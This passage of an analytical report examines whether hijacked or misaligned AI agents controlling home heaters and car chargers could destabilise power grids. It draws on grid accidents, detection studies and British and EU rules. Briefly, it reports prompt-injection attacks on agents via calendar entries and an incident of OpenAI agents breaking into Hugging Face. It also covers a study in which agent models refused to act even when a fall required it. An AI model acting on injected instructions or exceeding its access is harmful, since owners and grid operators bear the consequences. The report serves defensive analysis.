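The 1,030-megawatt figure is therefore best read as an estimate for a British grid without the batteries added since. NESO's figure of 2,000 megawatts is a better guide to the present grid. The operator has an interest in its plan looking safe, but its model closely reproduced the frequency recorded during the March 2025 failure. A consultancy also rebuilt the simulation in different software and got the same results. This is good evidence that NESO programmed its equations correctly, but the equations could still omit something important.

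### Evidence from accidents

Three accidents show how real grids have responded to sudden changes of 1,500 megawatts or more.

| | Britain, 9 August 2019 | Virginia, 10 July 2024 | Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change | About 2,100 MW of generation lost | About 1,500 MW of demand lost | About 2,000 MW of generation lost in 20 seconds, then much more |
| Effect on the grid | Frequency fell to 48.8 Hz | Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and voltage to 7% above nominal | Voltage rose out of control, then frequency collapsed |
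| Customers affected | Over 1 million lost power | 60 data centres went onto backup power | All of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power |
| Official cause | Two large power stations did not stay connected after a lightning strike | Data centres' own protection reacted to faults on a transmission line | Several failures to control voltage, which reinforced one another |

The first and last columns show similar amounts of power, but Britain had a limited power cut and Iberia had a system blackout.

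### Britain in 2019

The British grid lost about twice as much power as its operator had prepared for. *GB Power System* (2019) records that the operator was holding 1,000 megawatts of response. According to Utility Week, the operator had sized this to cover the largest single loss possible at the time, 967 megawatts, and Ofgem said this left a "narrow margin for error".

The lightning strike would not normally have mattered much, but TNEI's *National Grid Power Outage Report Published* describes how the Hornsea offshore wind farm cut its output by 737 megawatts and the Little Barford gas station lost 641. The grid lost about another 500 megawatts when small generators' own protection disconnected them unnecessarily. In *Companies pay £10.5 million over 9 August power cut*, Ofgem blamed the two large stations for not staying connected.

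Load shedding then worked, but less efficiently than it appeared to. It disconnected about 970 megawatts of demand by the official count (TNEI gives 931), but about 600 megawatts of small generation went off at the same point. Cutting off more than a million customers may therefore have relieved the grid by as little as 370 megawatts. This is an example of the weakness that worries Bell, and it will grow as households install more solar panels.

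The power cut had disproportionately large secondary effects. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) counted more than 500 disrupted rail services, and the rail regulator found that software flaws on some trains had prolonged the delays. Load shedding that is brief and successful can still do considerable harm when other systems cope badly with it.

A fleet that suddenly added 2,100 megawatts of demand that afternoon would have had a similar effect on frequency, and some customers would probably have lost power while the grid kept running. The same change would probably have a smaller effect today. NESO simulated the 2019 losses again with the fast response it now holds, and reports that frequency would stay above 49.5 hertz. Batteries are not the only reason for the improvement, because some of those simulations also assume that the small generators would stay connected, now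 that a national programme has changed their protection settings.

### Virginia in 2024 and 2026

The Virginia event is the closest real counterpart to a fleet switching off. NERC's *Incident Review Large Load Loss* traces it to a fault on a 230-kilovolt line. The line faulted six times in succession, each time for less than a tenth of a second, and each fault caused a sharp dip in voltage nearby. Power Magazine reports that the grid's equipment cleared all six faults correctly. The data centres switched themselves to backup power, and no electricity company disconnected them.

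Most of the demand, about 1,260 megawatts, dropped off the grid at the third dip. Many backup systems are set not to return to the grid automatically after several faults in a short time, so staff spent hours switching them back by hand. Shared default settings could also make many home devices respond in the same way.

Frequency hardly moved, but voltage was more of a problem. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that voltage rises when demand disappears because less power is flowing through the grid. Operators had to switch off voltage-support equipment to bring the voltage down. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* quotes NERC as saying that voltage never reached a level that threatened reliability.

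A much larger drop in demand followed in the same area on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power after another line fault. The drop exceeded the sudden loss for which continental Europe holds reserves. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, called it the largest such event PJM had experienced. PJM reduced generation and brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, where the standard allows 30, though it again had to lower voltage. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres "should not disconnect" for a fault that the grid had cleared normally.

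These events suggest that a fleet is unlikely to collapse the eastern North American grid just by switching off a few thousand megawatts of demand. They are weaker evidence about other grids, because this one is among the largest in the world. A change of 3,800 megawatts would be a much larger share of demand in Britain. They are also weak evidence about a fleet that switches demand on, because generators can usually reduce their output quickly but can raise it only if they have capacity in reserve.

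The slow, manual return to the grid may also have helped, because operators would have faced a second sudden change, in the opposite direction, if all of that demand had come back at once. When it approved NESO's plan, Ofgem noted Bell's advice that the operator should manage the risks from large loads reconnecting as well as disconnecting.

### Spain and Portugal in 2025

Before the blackout, the Iberian grid looked well prepared by the usual measures. An early assessment by EPRI (2025), the US electricity industry's research institute, found that the grid had "plenty of inertia" and enough reserve to cover the loss of two nuclear units, about 2,000 megawatts. According to Digital Substation, the grid had also met the N-1 rule throughout that morning.

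The first large losses were about as large as the reserves could cover. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, lists three groups of disconnections in south-west Spain, mostly of solar and wind farms: 355, 727 and 928 megawatts, or 2,010 megawatts in total. The grid might well have survived if a shortage of power had been the only problem.

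But voltage was already rising. Generators that absorb reactive power hold voltage down. When some of them disconnected because voltage was too high, it rose further, and more disconnected. Lightly loaded transmission lines also push voltage up, and the power flowing through the lines fell, partly because operators had just changed the flows to calm earlier oscillations. Within seconds, Spain and Portugal lost their connection to the rest of the European grid.

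Several defences were too slow or had the wrong settings. Many Spanish wind and solar farms kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their active power, so they didn't respond when voltage changed. Some conventional generators gave less voltage support than the rules required. Operators had to manually connect equipment that absorbs reactive power, and only about 58% of that capacity was in use a minute before the collapse.

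Automatic load shedding started but could not stop the blackout. It responds to low frequency, and in this case frequency fell because high voltage had caused generators to disconnect. Cutting off customers could even have raised the voltage further, since voltage tends to rise when less power flows through the grid. In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, load shedding saved the simulated grid after every large rise in demand, but the simulations did not include a cascade like this one.

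The blackout therefore supports giving voltage as much attention as frequency, and inverters as much as appliances. It is poor evidence that a household fleet could cause a similar blackout, because the three large groups of disconnections were at big power plants. Household solar panels may have contributed later. One inverter company reported that small systems, including some on homes, disconnected as voltage rose, but these were reacting to the disturbance, as the data centres in Virginia had done.

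The effect of losing 2,000 megawatts also depends on how well voltage is controlled at the time, so that figure is not a fixed threshold for blacking out Iberia. The same loss might have done little on a day when voltage was under control, and a smaller one might have been enough to start the cascade on 28 April. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the event the first of its kind in Europe and attributes it to many interacting factors. The panel says the technology to prevent a repeat is already available. Its recommendations include generators that adjust to voltage automatically and emergency plans that can handle fast voltage changes.

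### Falling inertia and growing batteries

A grid becomes easier to disturb as conventional power stations close and it loses their inertia, but harder to disturb as it gains fast batteries. The net effect depends on which change is happening faster.

In Britain, batteries appear to be making up for the loss of inertia. The grid operator, NESO, calculates that lowering the minimum inertia from 140,000 to 102,000 megawatt-seconds leaves the risk of frequency falling to 48.8 hertz almost unchanged, at about once in 26 years. NESO also simulated the December 2023 failure with inertia at the new minimum instead of the 172,000 megawatt-seconds recorded at the time, and frequency fell only 0.026 hertz further.

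NESO prefers batteries because of their cost. Keeping the risk steady at the lower inertia requires about £22,000 a year of extra battery response, a tiny fraction of what NESO expects to save. The further 200 megawatts in the approved plan costs about £3.2 million a year and reduces the risk of load shedding to about once in 30 years.

Inertia and batteries are not interchangeable, though. In NESO's results, the amount of fast response largely determines whether frequency reaches the load-shedding level, while inertia affects how quickly it gets there. Once the batteries and other reserves are at full output, only inertia and the small natural drop in demand slow the fall. Maksud and Lakshminarayana's simulation without batteries shows how much a little extra demand can then lower frequency. A 900-megawatt rise in demand took it to 49.5 hertz, and about 130 megawatts more took it to 48.8.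 A low-inertia grid with plenty of batteries may therefore handle most disturbances better than an older grid did, yet leave its emergency protection less time to act when a disturbance is too large.

British rules require most plants connected since April 2019, including batteries, to raise their output when frequency drops below 49.5 hertz, if they have capacity to spare. NESO leaves this extra protection out of its calculations because it can't be sure how much would be available. Grid batteries are becoming more common, so the uncounted protection is probably growing.

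NESO will also lower the minimum gradually, first to 110,000 megawatt-seconds and then, after watching the results for at least ten weeks, to 102,000. It can pause or reverse the change. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026) requires the next official assessment by 1 April 2027.

Other grids may be replacing their conventional power stations at a different pace. A grid that closed them before adding enough fast response would become easier to disturb, even if the number of connected homes stayed the same. Batteries that respond only to frequency would not have prevented the Iberian collapse, which began with a voltage problem on a grid that had more than enough inertia.

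## Whether an attack would be noticed and stopped

Reserves and load shedding respond to a sudden change in demand whatever its cause. They may keep a grid running through one attack, but they don't stop the attacker from using the hijacked fleet again. To prevent that, someone has to identify the devices responsible and cut off the commands that reach them. The organisations that could do this each see a different part of the chain between an agent and the grid.

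### Who can see what

| Who | What they see | What they usually can't see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | Frequency, total demand and flows on major lines | Which homes or software caused a change | Call on reserves, adjust generators, order power cuts |
| Local network company | Power and voltage at its substations | The commands behind a change | Disconnect a circuit |
| Device or agent vendor | Commands, accounts and their timing | The condition of the grid | Refuse commands, revoke access, withdraw software |
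| Household | Its own appliances and bills | Whether other homes are affected | Override or unplug an appliance |

A grid operator would notice a large disturbance within seconds, because a change in demand anywhere moves the frequency across the whole grid. For the same reason, a frequency reading gives little indication of where the change began. A sudden fall in frequency might come from hijacked heaters, a failed power station or the start of a smart tariff's cheap period. The operator can soon rule out a failed power station because it monitors large plants directly, but it has no comparable view of homes. After the Virginia disturbance of 2024, investigators could trace the missing demand to 60 data centres. If the same demand had been spread over hundreds of thousands of homes, they would have had no short list of sites to contact.

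A local network company can narrow the search to particular substations. Each may serve thousands of homes, though, with appliances from many manufacturers.

Vendors are in the best position to stop an attack because the commands pass through their systems. A charger manufacturer can see that one account has sent the same instruction to thousands of customers, and can block that account without cutting off anyone's electricity. An agent provider can see instructions to several brands of appliance at once. But neither can tell from its own records whether the grid is in trouble, so a vendor may not look for an attack until the grid operator warns it, and the operator relies on the vendor to block the commands.

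Having the records doesn't guarantee that a vendor will notice anything, as OpenAI's late detection of its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face showed.

### Finding an attack in the grid's measurements

Lakshminarayana, Sthapit and colleagues tried to give operators a better idea of an attack's source by using readings from sensors that many operators already have at substations (*Data-Driven Detection and Identification of IoT-Enabled Load-Altering Attacks in Power Grids*, 2021). In their simulations, each sensor measured the frequency and timing of the voltage wave 50 times a second.

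Their best method compares the readings with equations that describe how the grid behaves when nobody is attacking it, then searches for the smallest set of places where manipulated demand would explain the difference. The researchers chose the smallest set because they expected an attacker to control demand in only a few places. That assumption fits a faulty update to a home-agent service less well, since the affected homes could be almost anywhere.

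On simulated grids with 6, 14 and 39 buses, the method estimated the strength of an attack with an average error of about 3%. An older technique was off by almost half on the 39-bus grid. The 3% figure measures how accurately the method estimated the size of an attack the researchers had introduced, not how often it would raise a false alarm. They suggested raising an alarm whenever the estimated change in demand exceeds normal fluctuations. The accidental loss of 1,500 megawatts in Virginia would probably have set off such an alarm too. The researchers left distinguishing attacks from ordinary faults to future work.

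The method also needed 12 to 16 seconds of readings in the faster simulations and 30 to 45 in the slower ones, plus about five seconds of calculation. When Huang and colleagues simulated a 10% rise in demand, load shedding began after about two and a half seconds. Detection would come too late to prevent the first power cut after a sudden change of that size, but it could help the operator prevent a second.

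*Anomaly-based Framework for Detecting Power Overloading Cyberattacks in Smart Grid AMI* (2024) describes a system that predicts how much electricity each home and neighbourhood should use and flags departures from the prediction. The paper reports high accuracy at both levels for four types of attack, and argues that a false alarm is safer than a missed attack. That is reasonable for a single alarm, but a system that monitors millions of homes could produce more false alarms than anyone can investigate.

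### Finding an attack in the commands

The same problem affects vendors. In *Benchmarking Cyberattack Detection in Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure with User Updates*, Chen, Jacob and Zhang (2026) studied the requests that a charging company receives. They point out that passwords and encryption aren't enough, because a compromised part of the system may still have permission to send requests, and those requests will be correctly formatted. The company therefore also has to judge whether each request makes sense.

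Attacks are harder to detect because drivers sometimes change their own charging requests. The researchers used records of 1,213 sessions on a charging network at Caltech, a university in California, in which drivers made 51 genuine changes to the energy or departure time they had requested. One driver cut a request from 68 kilowatt-hours to 34. A detector that treated every such change as an attack would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

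Chen and colleagues trained their detector only on normal sessions. It scores how unusual each request is and how unusual the change that led to it was, and raises an alarm if the combined score is too high. They tested it on 252 genuine requests and 1,505 simulated malicious ones.

| Type of request | Number tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks | 1,505 | Detected 1,060 (70%) |
| All genuine requests | 252 | Wrongly flagged 12 (4.8%) |
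| Genuine changes by drivers (included above) | 9 | Accepted all 9 |

Of the 22 types of detector they compared, this one had the best overall score. Eight others raised no false alarms but caught just under half of the attacks. Attacks also outnumbered genuine requests six to one in the test, but they would be rare in practice. If a company handled 100,000 requests and 100 were malicious, then at the rates in the table it would catch about 70 of those and wrongly flag almost 4,800 genuine requests, so only about one alarm in 70 would be real. The company could not sensibly block a customer's charging on the basis of an alarm alone. Chen and colleagues describe their detector as an aid to decisions that must also take into account the inconvenience to users.

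The detector also judges each session separately. A vendor looking for a hijacked fleet has more evidence, because it can check whether many customers' requests changed in a similar way at about the same time. A single odd request is weak evidence of hijacking, but thousands within a minute would be hard to explain by drivers changing their plans. The researchers left this kind of comparison to a separate study.

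Another approach is to monitor the charger itself. *A Hybrid Intrusion Detection System for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure* (2026) describes a system that combines records of activity on the charger's computer with measurements of its power consumption. The system recognised 96% of normal activity correctly, but its detection rate ranged from about a third for one type of attack to 100% for another, a difference that a single accuracy figure can obscure.

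### Running the grid with extra margin

An operator could instead prepare for an attack it might never detect. Soltan, Mittal and Poor proposed two ways to do this in their 2019 paper on protecting the grid. Both change how the operator sets the output of each running generator. Normally the operator looks for the cheapest combination of outputs that meets demand without overloading any line. The new methods also require that no line would become overloaded if an attacker raised or lowered demand at every location by up to a chosen percentage.

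The first method, SAFE, builds in a safety margin and needs only one calculation. The second, IMMUNE, starts with the cheapest plan and works out the worst overload an attack could cause on each line. It then lowers the permitted flow on the lines at risk and recalculates the plan, repeating both steps until no attack of the chosen size would overload any line. IMMUNE takes longer but usually produces a cheaper plan.

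The costs below are for a 39-bus research model of New England's grid, which costs $41,264 an hour to run without either method.

| Largest change in demand covered | Extra cost with SAFE | Extra cost with IMMUNE |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 6% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 7% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| 8% | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| 9% | No solution found | 5.3% |

These percentages follow from the hourly costs that Soltan and colleagues list. In their introduction, they say that at 8%, IMMUNE adds only 2% to the cost, which doesn't match their results.

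Protection against small changes is cheap, but the cost rises steeply near the limit of what the grid can withstand. On a 30-bus test grid, protection against changes of up to 22% cost nothing extra because the cheapest plan already met the protection requirement. At 30%, SAFE added almost 9% to the cost and IMMUNE failed to find a solution. An operator would therefore have to run the calculation on its own grid to find out whether it could afford the protection.

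Neither method protects against a fall in frequency. The calculation leaves out voltage, so the methods also could not be relied on to prevent a cascade like the Iberian one.

The main economic objection is that the operator pays for the margin every hour, even though attacks are very rare. *Mitigating Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids Using Cyber-Resilient Economic Dispatch* (Chu, Lakshminarayana and colleagues, 2022) adds that an operator who can't know an attacker's abilities has to assume the worst, which raises the cost further. The paper proposes running the grid normally until a detector reports an attack. Batteries and other equipment connected through inverters would then respond more strongly to changes in frequency, keeping the grid stable until somebody isolates the compromised devices.

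This saves money when there is no attack but makes the defence depend on the detector. The researchers' calculation allows for errors in the estimated strength of the attack, but an alarm must still trigger it, and the inverters must have some spare capacity at that point.

No operator appears to have reported using SAFE, IMMUNE or the method from Chu and colleagues on a working grid. The detection studies above also used only simulations or recorded data.

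### Safeguards in devices

Random delays, by contrast, are already legally required for car chargers in Britain. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a charger must by default wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its power. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds.

If many chargers would otherwise add 600 megawatts at midnight, spreading their start times evenly over the next 600 seconds makes demand rise by about one megawatt per second. Reserves can follow that rise much more easily than a sudden jump. A driver who wants a fully charged car by morning will hardly notice a ten-minute wait.

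Under the rules, owners can cancel the delay, and it doesn't apply when a charger is providing a grid-balancing service that depends on a fast response. Random delays therefore work better against accidental coincidences, such as many homes following the same tariff, than against sabotage, which they can't fully prevent.

The same regulations require chargers to keep working if they lose their internet connection and to let owners override the charging schedule and any remote control of demand, so households keep some control if a vendor's service fails. Default charging hours must avoid 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays, when demand is high.

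Built-in safety limits, such as a charger's maximum current, protect the wiring, the appliance and the people in the house rather than the grid. A charger working normally at full power stays within these limits, however many others start at the same moment.

A rate limit addresses that gap by capping how much demand a service can switch within a given time. The vendor is best placed to apply it because no single device can detect what the others are doing. The cap would need to sit outside the AI model and apply to every command, so that a persuasive instruction could not change it. It would also slow down virtual power plants, which are sometimes valuable because they respond quickly. To deal with this, the vendor could allow faster changes only when the grid operator has asked for them.

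### Safeguards in agents

After the calendar attacks, Google introduced separate approval for sensitive actions. This works best for things an agent seldom does, such as turning on a boiler while nobody is home. For routine charging, an owner could approve a range in advance, such as midnight to six, and the agent would need new approval only to go outside it.

Approval would be less of a burden if agents could reliably tell their owner's wishes from everything else they see and hear. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17 short video clips staged in a home. In 14 of them, the right decision was not to act, because the apparent command came from, for example, a television or people talking to each other. The other three called for action, including one that showed a person who had really fallen.

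| System | Acted when it should not have | Acted when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors for keywords, poses and on-screen text | 14 of 14 | 3 of 3 |
| AI model with video | 0 or 1 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| AI model with video and a speech transcript | 4 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| AI model with video and sound | 0 or 1 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Several AI models or model calls combined | 0 or 1 of 14 | 0 or 1 of 3 |

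The AI models were safe mainly because they almost never acted. The most accurate model got 82% of the 17 clips right by refusing to act in any of them, and every model missed the fall. The model with sound often chose to ask the user, but it changed its decision on 16 of the 17 clips when the researchers repeated the test.

This is a pilot with very few cases, and the researchers assigned the simple detectors' responses instead of running real detectors. It also tests confusion about sounds and images in the room, while the calendar attacks hid instructions in text. Still, it suggests why a low rate of harmful actions isn't enough to recommend a defence. Owners won't keep an agent that ignores them, and they may turn off a safeguard that makes it do so.

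Zhang and colleagues found that the simple detectors and the video model were never both right about the same clip. A perfect method for choosing between them would have reached 94%, but nobody has built one. Heating and charging could use a similar pairing, in which the model interprets what the owner wants and ordinary software blocks any action outside fixed limits.

### Revoking access

If these safeguards fail, a vendor can still revoke access. A charger manufacturer could stop accepting the digital tokens that a compromised agent service uses, which would block the service's commands to every charger of that brand. The agent provider could suspend device control across all brands while leaving other functions running. Both measures would also affect customers whose agents were working properly, so a company might hesitate if it isn't sure it is under attack.

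Revoking access stops new commands but doesn't undo earlier ones. Chargers already running may continue until the car is full, and the vendor may have to return them to their normal schedules. Doing this everywhere at once would cause another sudden change in demand, the same risk Bell raised about large loads reconnecting. The vendor would do better to tell the grid operator first and then restore homes gradually.

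### Rules in Britain

Britain plans to license companies that control household appliances remotely. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) sets out the government's decisions from August. The government intends to open applications in March 2027 and make the licence compulsory in March 2028, subject to Parliament. It wants 10 to 12 gigawatts of flexible demand from consumers by 2030, several times the 1.8-gigawatt loss that NESO is preparing for.

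A company will count as a "load controller" if it creates a signal that controls an appliance's electricity use, or alters such a signal to change its effect. Instructing a charger to start at one in the morning or to draw no more than five kilowatts in the early evening counts, but sending it a list of electricity prices from which it sets its own charging does not.

Licensed companies will have to consider the foreseeable effects of their instructions on appliances and the wider electricity system, check their data for irregularities, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. No other planned rule comes as close to a safeguard against a fleet acting in unison. Of the 25 organisations that commented on it, 14 agreed and six disagreed. Those who disagreed mostly found terms such as "unintended or adverse consequences" too broad. The government kept the requirement and promised guidance.

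Cybersecurity requirements will depend partly on a company's size, with stricter requirements starting at 300 megawatts. That is a sixth of the 1,800-megawatt loss the grid is prepared for, so the stricter requirements should apply well before one company could exceed that limit. However, several smaller companies might rely on the same AI model, and together they could control much more demand than any one of them does alone. Newly licensed companies will have 18 months from March 2028, until September 2029, to show that they meet the relevant security standard.

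The biggest question for home agents is whether a planned licence exemption would cover them. It would apply to load control that benefits the consumer and isn't meant to provide services to network operators or electricity traders. The government's example is a manufacturer that optimises its own device. An agent that charges the car at the cheapest hour to save its owner money seems to fit this description too. The *Electricity Act 1989 load control licence regulations 2026 consultation draft* also excludes an appliance's own user, so a householder who runs an agent on a home computer would probably not need a licence either.

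The exemption sensibly spares manufacturers unnecessary paperwork, but the grid responds to the size and speed of a change in demand, regardless of who benefits. If the exemption's final wording covers home agents, the licence would not address the kind of coincidence Bell warned about with smart tariffs. Product rules would still apply to the appliances. From the end of 2027, new home batteries and car chargers must meet minimum technical requirements, and electric heating appliances must have smart functions.

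Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026) includes terms for revoking a licence. The threat of losing a licence gives companies a reason to take security seriously, but revoking one would not stop an attack in progress. Ofgem will treat a licence as granted if it can't decide on an application before the transition period ends, so some companies may hold a licence before Ofgem has finished checking them.

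### Rules in Germany and the EU

Germany has gone further in controlling the route commands take. For several purposes, German law requires network companies and others to reach equipment such as heat pumps, solar inverters and batteries through a secure channel in the customer's smart-meter gateway. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) must certify the gateways. A common official channel makes it clearer who can send commands and gives regulators one system to inspect.

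One weakness could also affect many homes. In *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure*, Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues (2026) found that encrypting the smart metering channel did not by itself guarantee that commands take effect on time. Delays could matter to the grid if they affected enough equipment. The researchers proposed stricter settings, changes to device software and an extension to the encryption standard. They did not study connections outside this channel, such as the manufacturers' cloud services that home agents normally use.

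Across the EU, the NIS2 Directive of 2022 sets security and incident-reporting duties for many medium-sized and large companies in essential sectors, including companies that pool customers' demand to sell flexibility and operators of public charging points. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers of connected products and software to design them securely and fix vulnerabilities during a support period. These duties extend to cloud services that a product needs to work. The act sets stricter checks for general-purpose smart home assistants. As adopted, it required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 2026, and most of its other requirements apply from December 2027. Neither law limits how much electricity demand one company may control.

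The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published joint guidance on AI agents in May 2026. Companies are free to ignore this guidance, unlike the British and EU rules.

### When every command is authorised

Most of these rules are meant to keep intruders out, which doesn't help if the model itself is misaligned. A vendor would then have to notice that commands from a trusted source were having unwanted effects.

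Behaviour-based detectors could still help, because they examine the request as well as the sender's permission. But the one that Chen and colleagues built learned what was normal from the behaviour of human drivers. Agents may change charging plans more often than people do, and for different reasons, so a vendor would have to retrain it on agents' requests. If most of those agents run on one model, the retrained detector would treat a habit they all share as normal.

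*Fair and Efficient Distributed EV Charging Coordination Using Threshold Cryptography* (2026) simulates a company that is authorised to schedule car charging and secretly favours some cars over others. The bias is hard to see in the totals, because the company's profit barely changes and drivers' combined payments fall only from $928.60 to $926.50. When each car could use cryptographic methods to check its own treatment, the affected cars detected the bias in the first scheduling round in which it occurred. Normal operation produced no false alarms.

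The checks increased scheduling time from a few thousandths of a second to about 1.6 seconds, which hardly matters for a car that charges all night. The experiment concerns fairness, not sabotage of the grid, and a home agent's decisions are harder to check than a charging formula. But it shows that households can sometimes detect misconduct that doesn't show up in the totals. A home device could similarly check an agent's actions against its owner's limits, using simple software that doesn't depend on the agent's model.

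Vendors could also introduce a new model in a small share of homes first and compare their electricity use with that of homes on the old one. A shared fault would then appear while too few homes had the new model to affect the grid. This would work less well for behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions, such as a heat wave or a storm warning, which may not occur during the trial.

Random delays and rate limits restrict sudden changes in demand even if nobody knows why the agents are acting together. The cause could be a hijacker, a misaligned model or a popular tariff. Once the vendor identifies a faulty model, it has to withdraw that model from every home, and the appliances need a safe schedule to follow without it.
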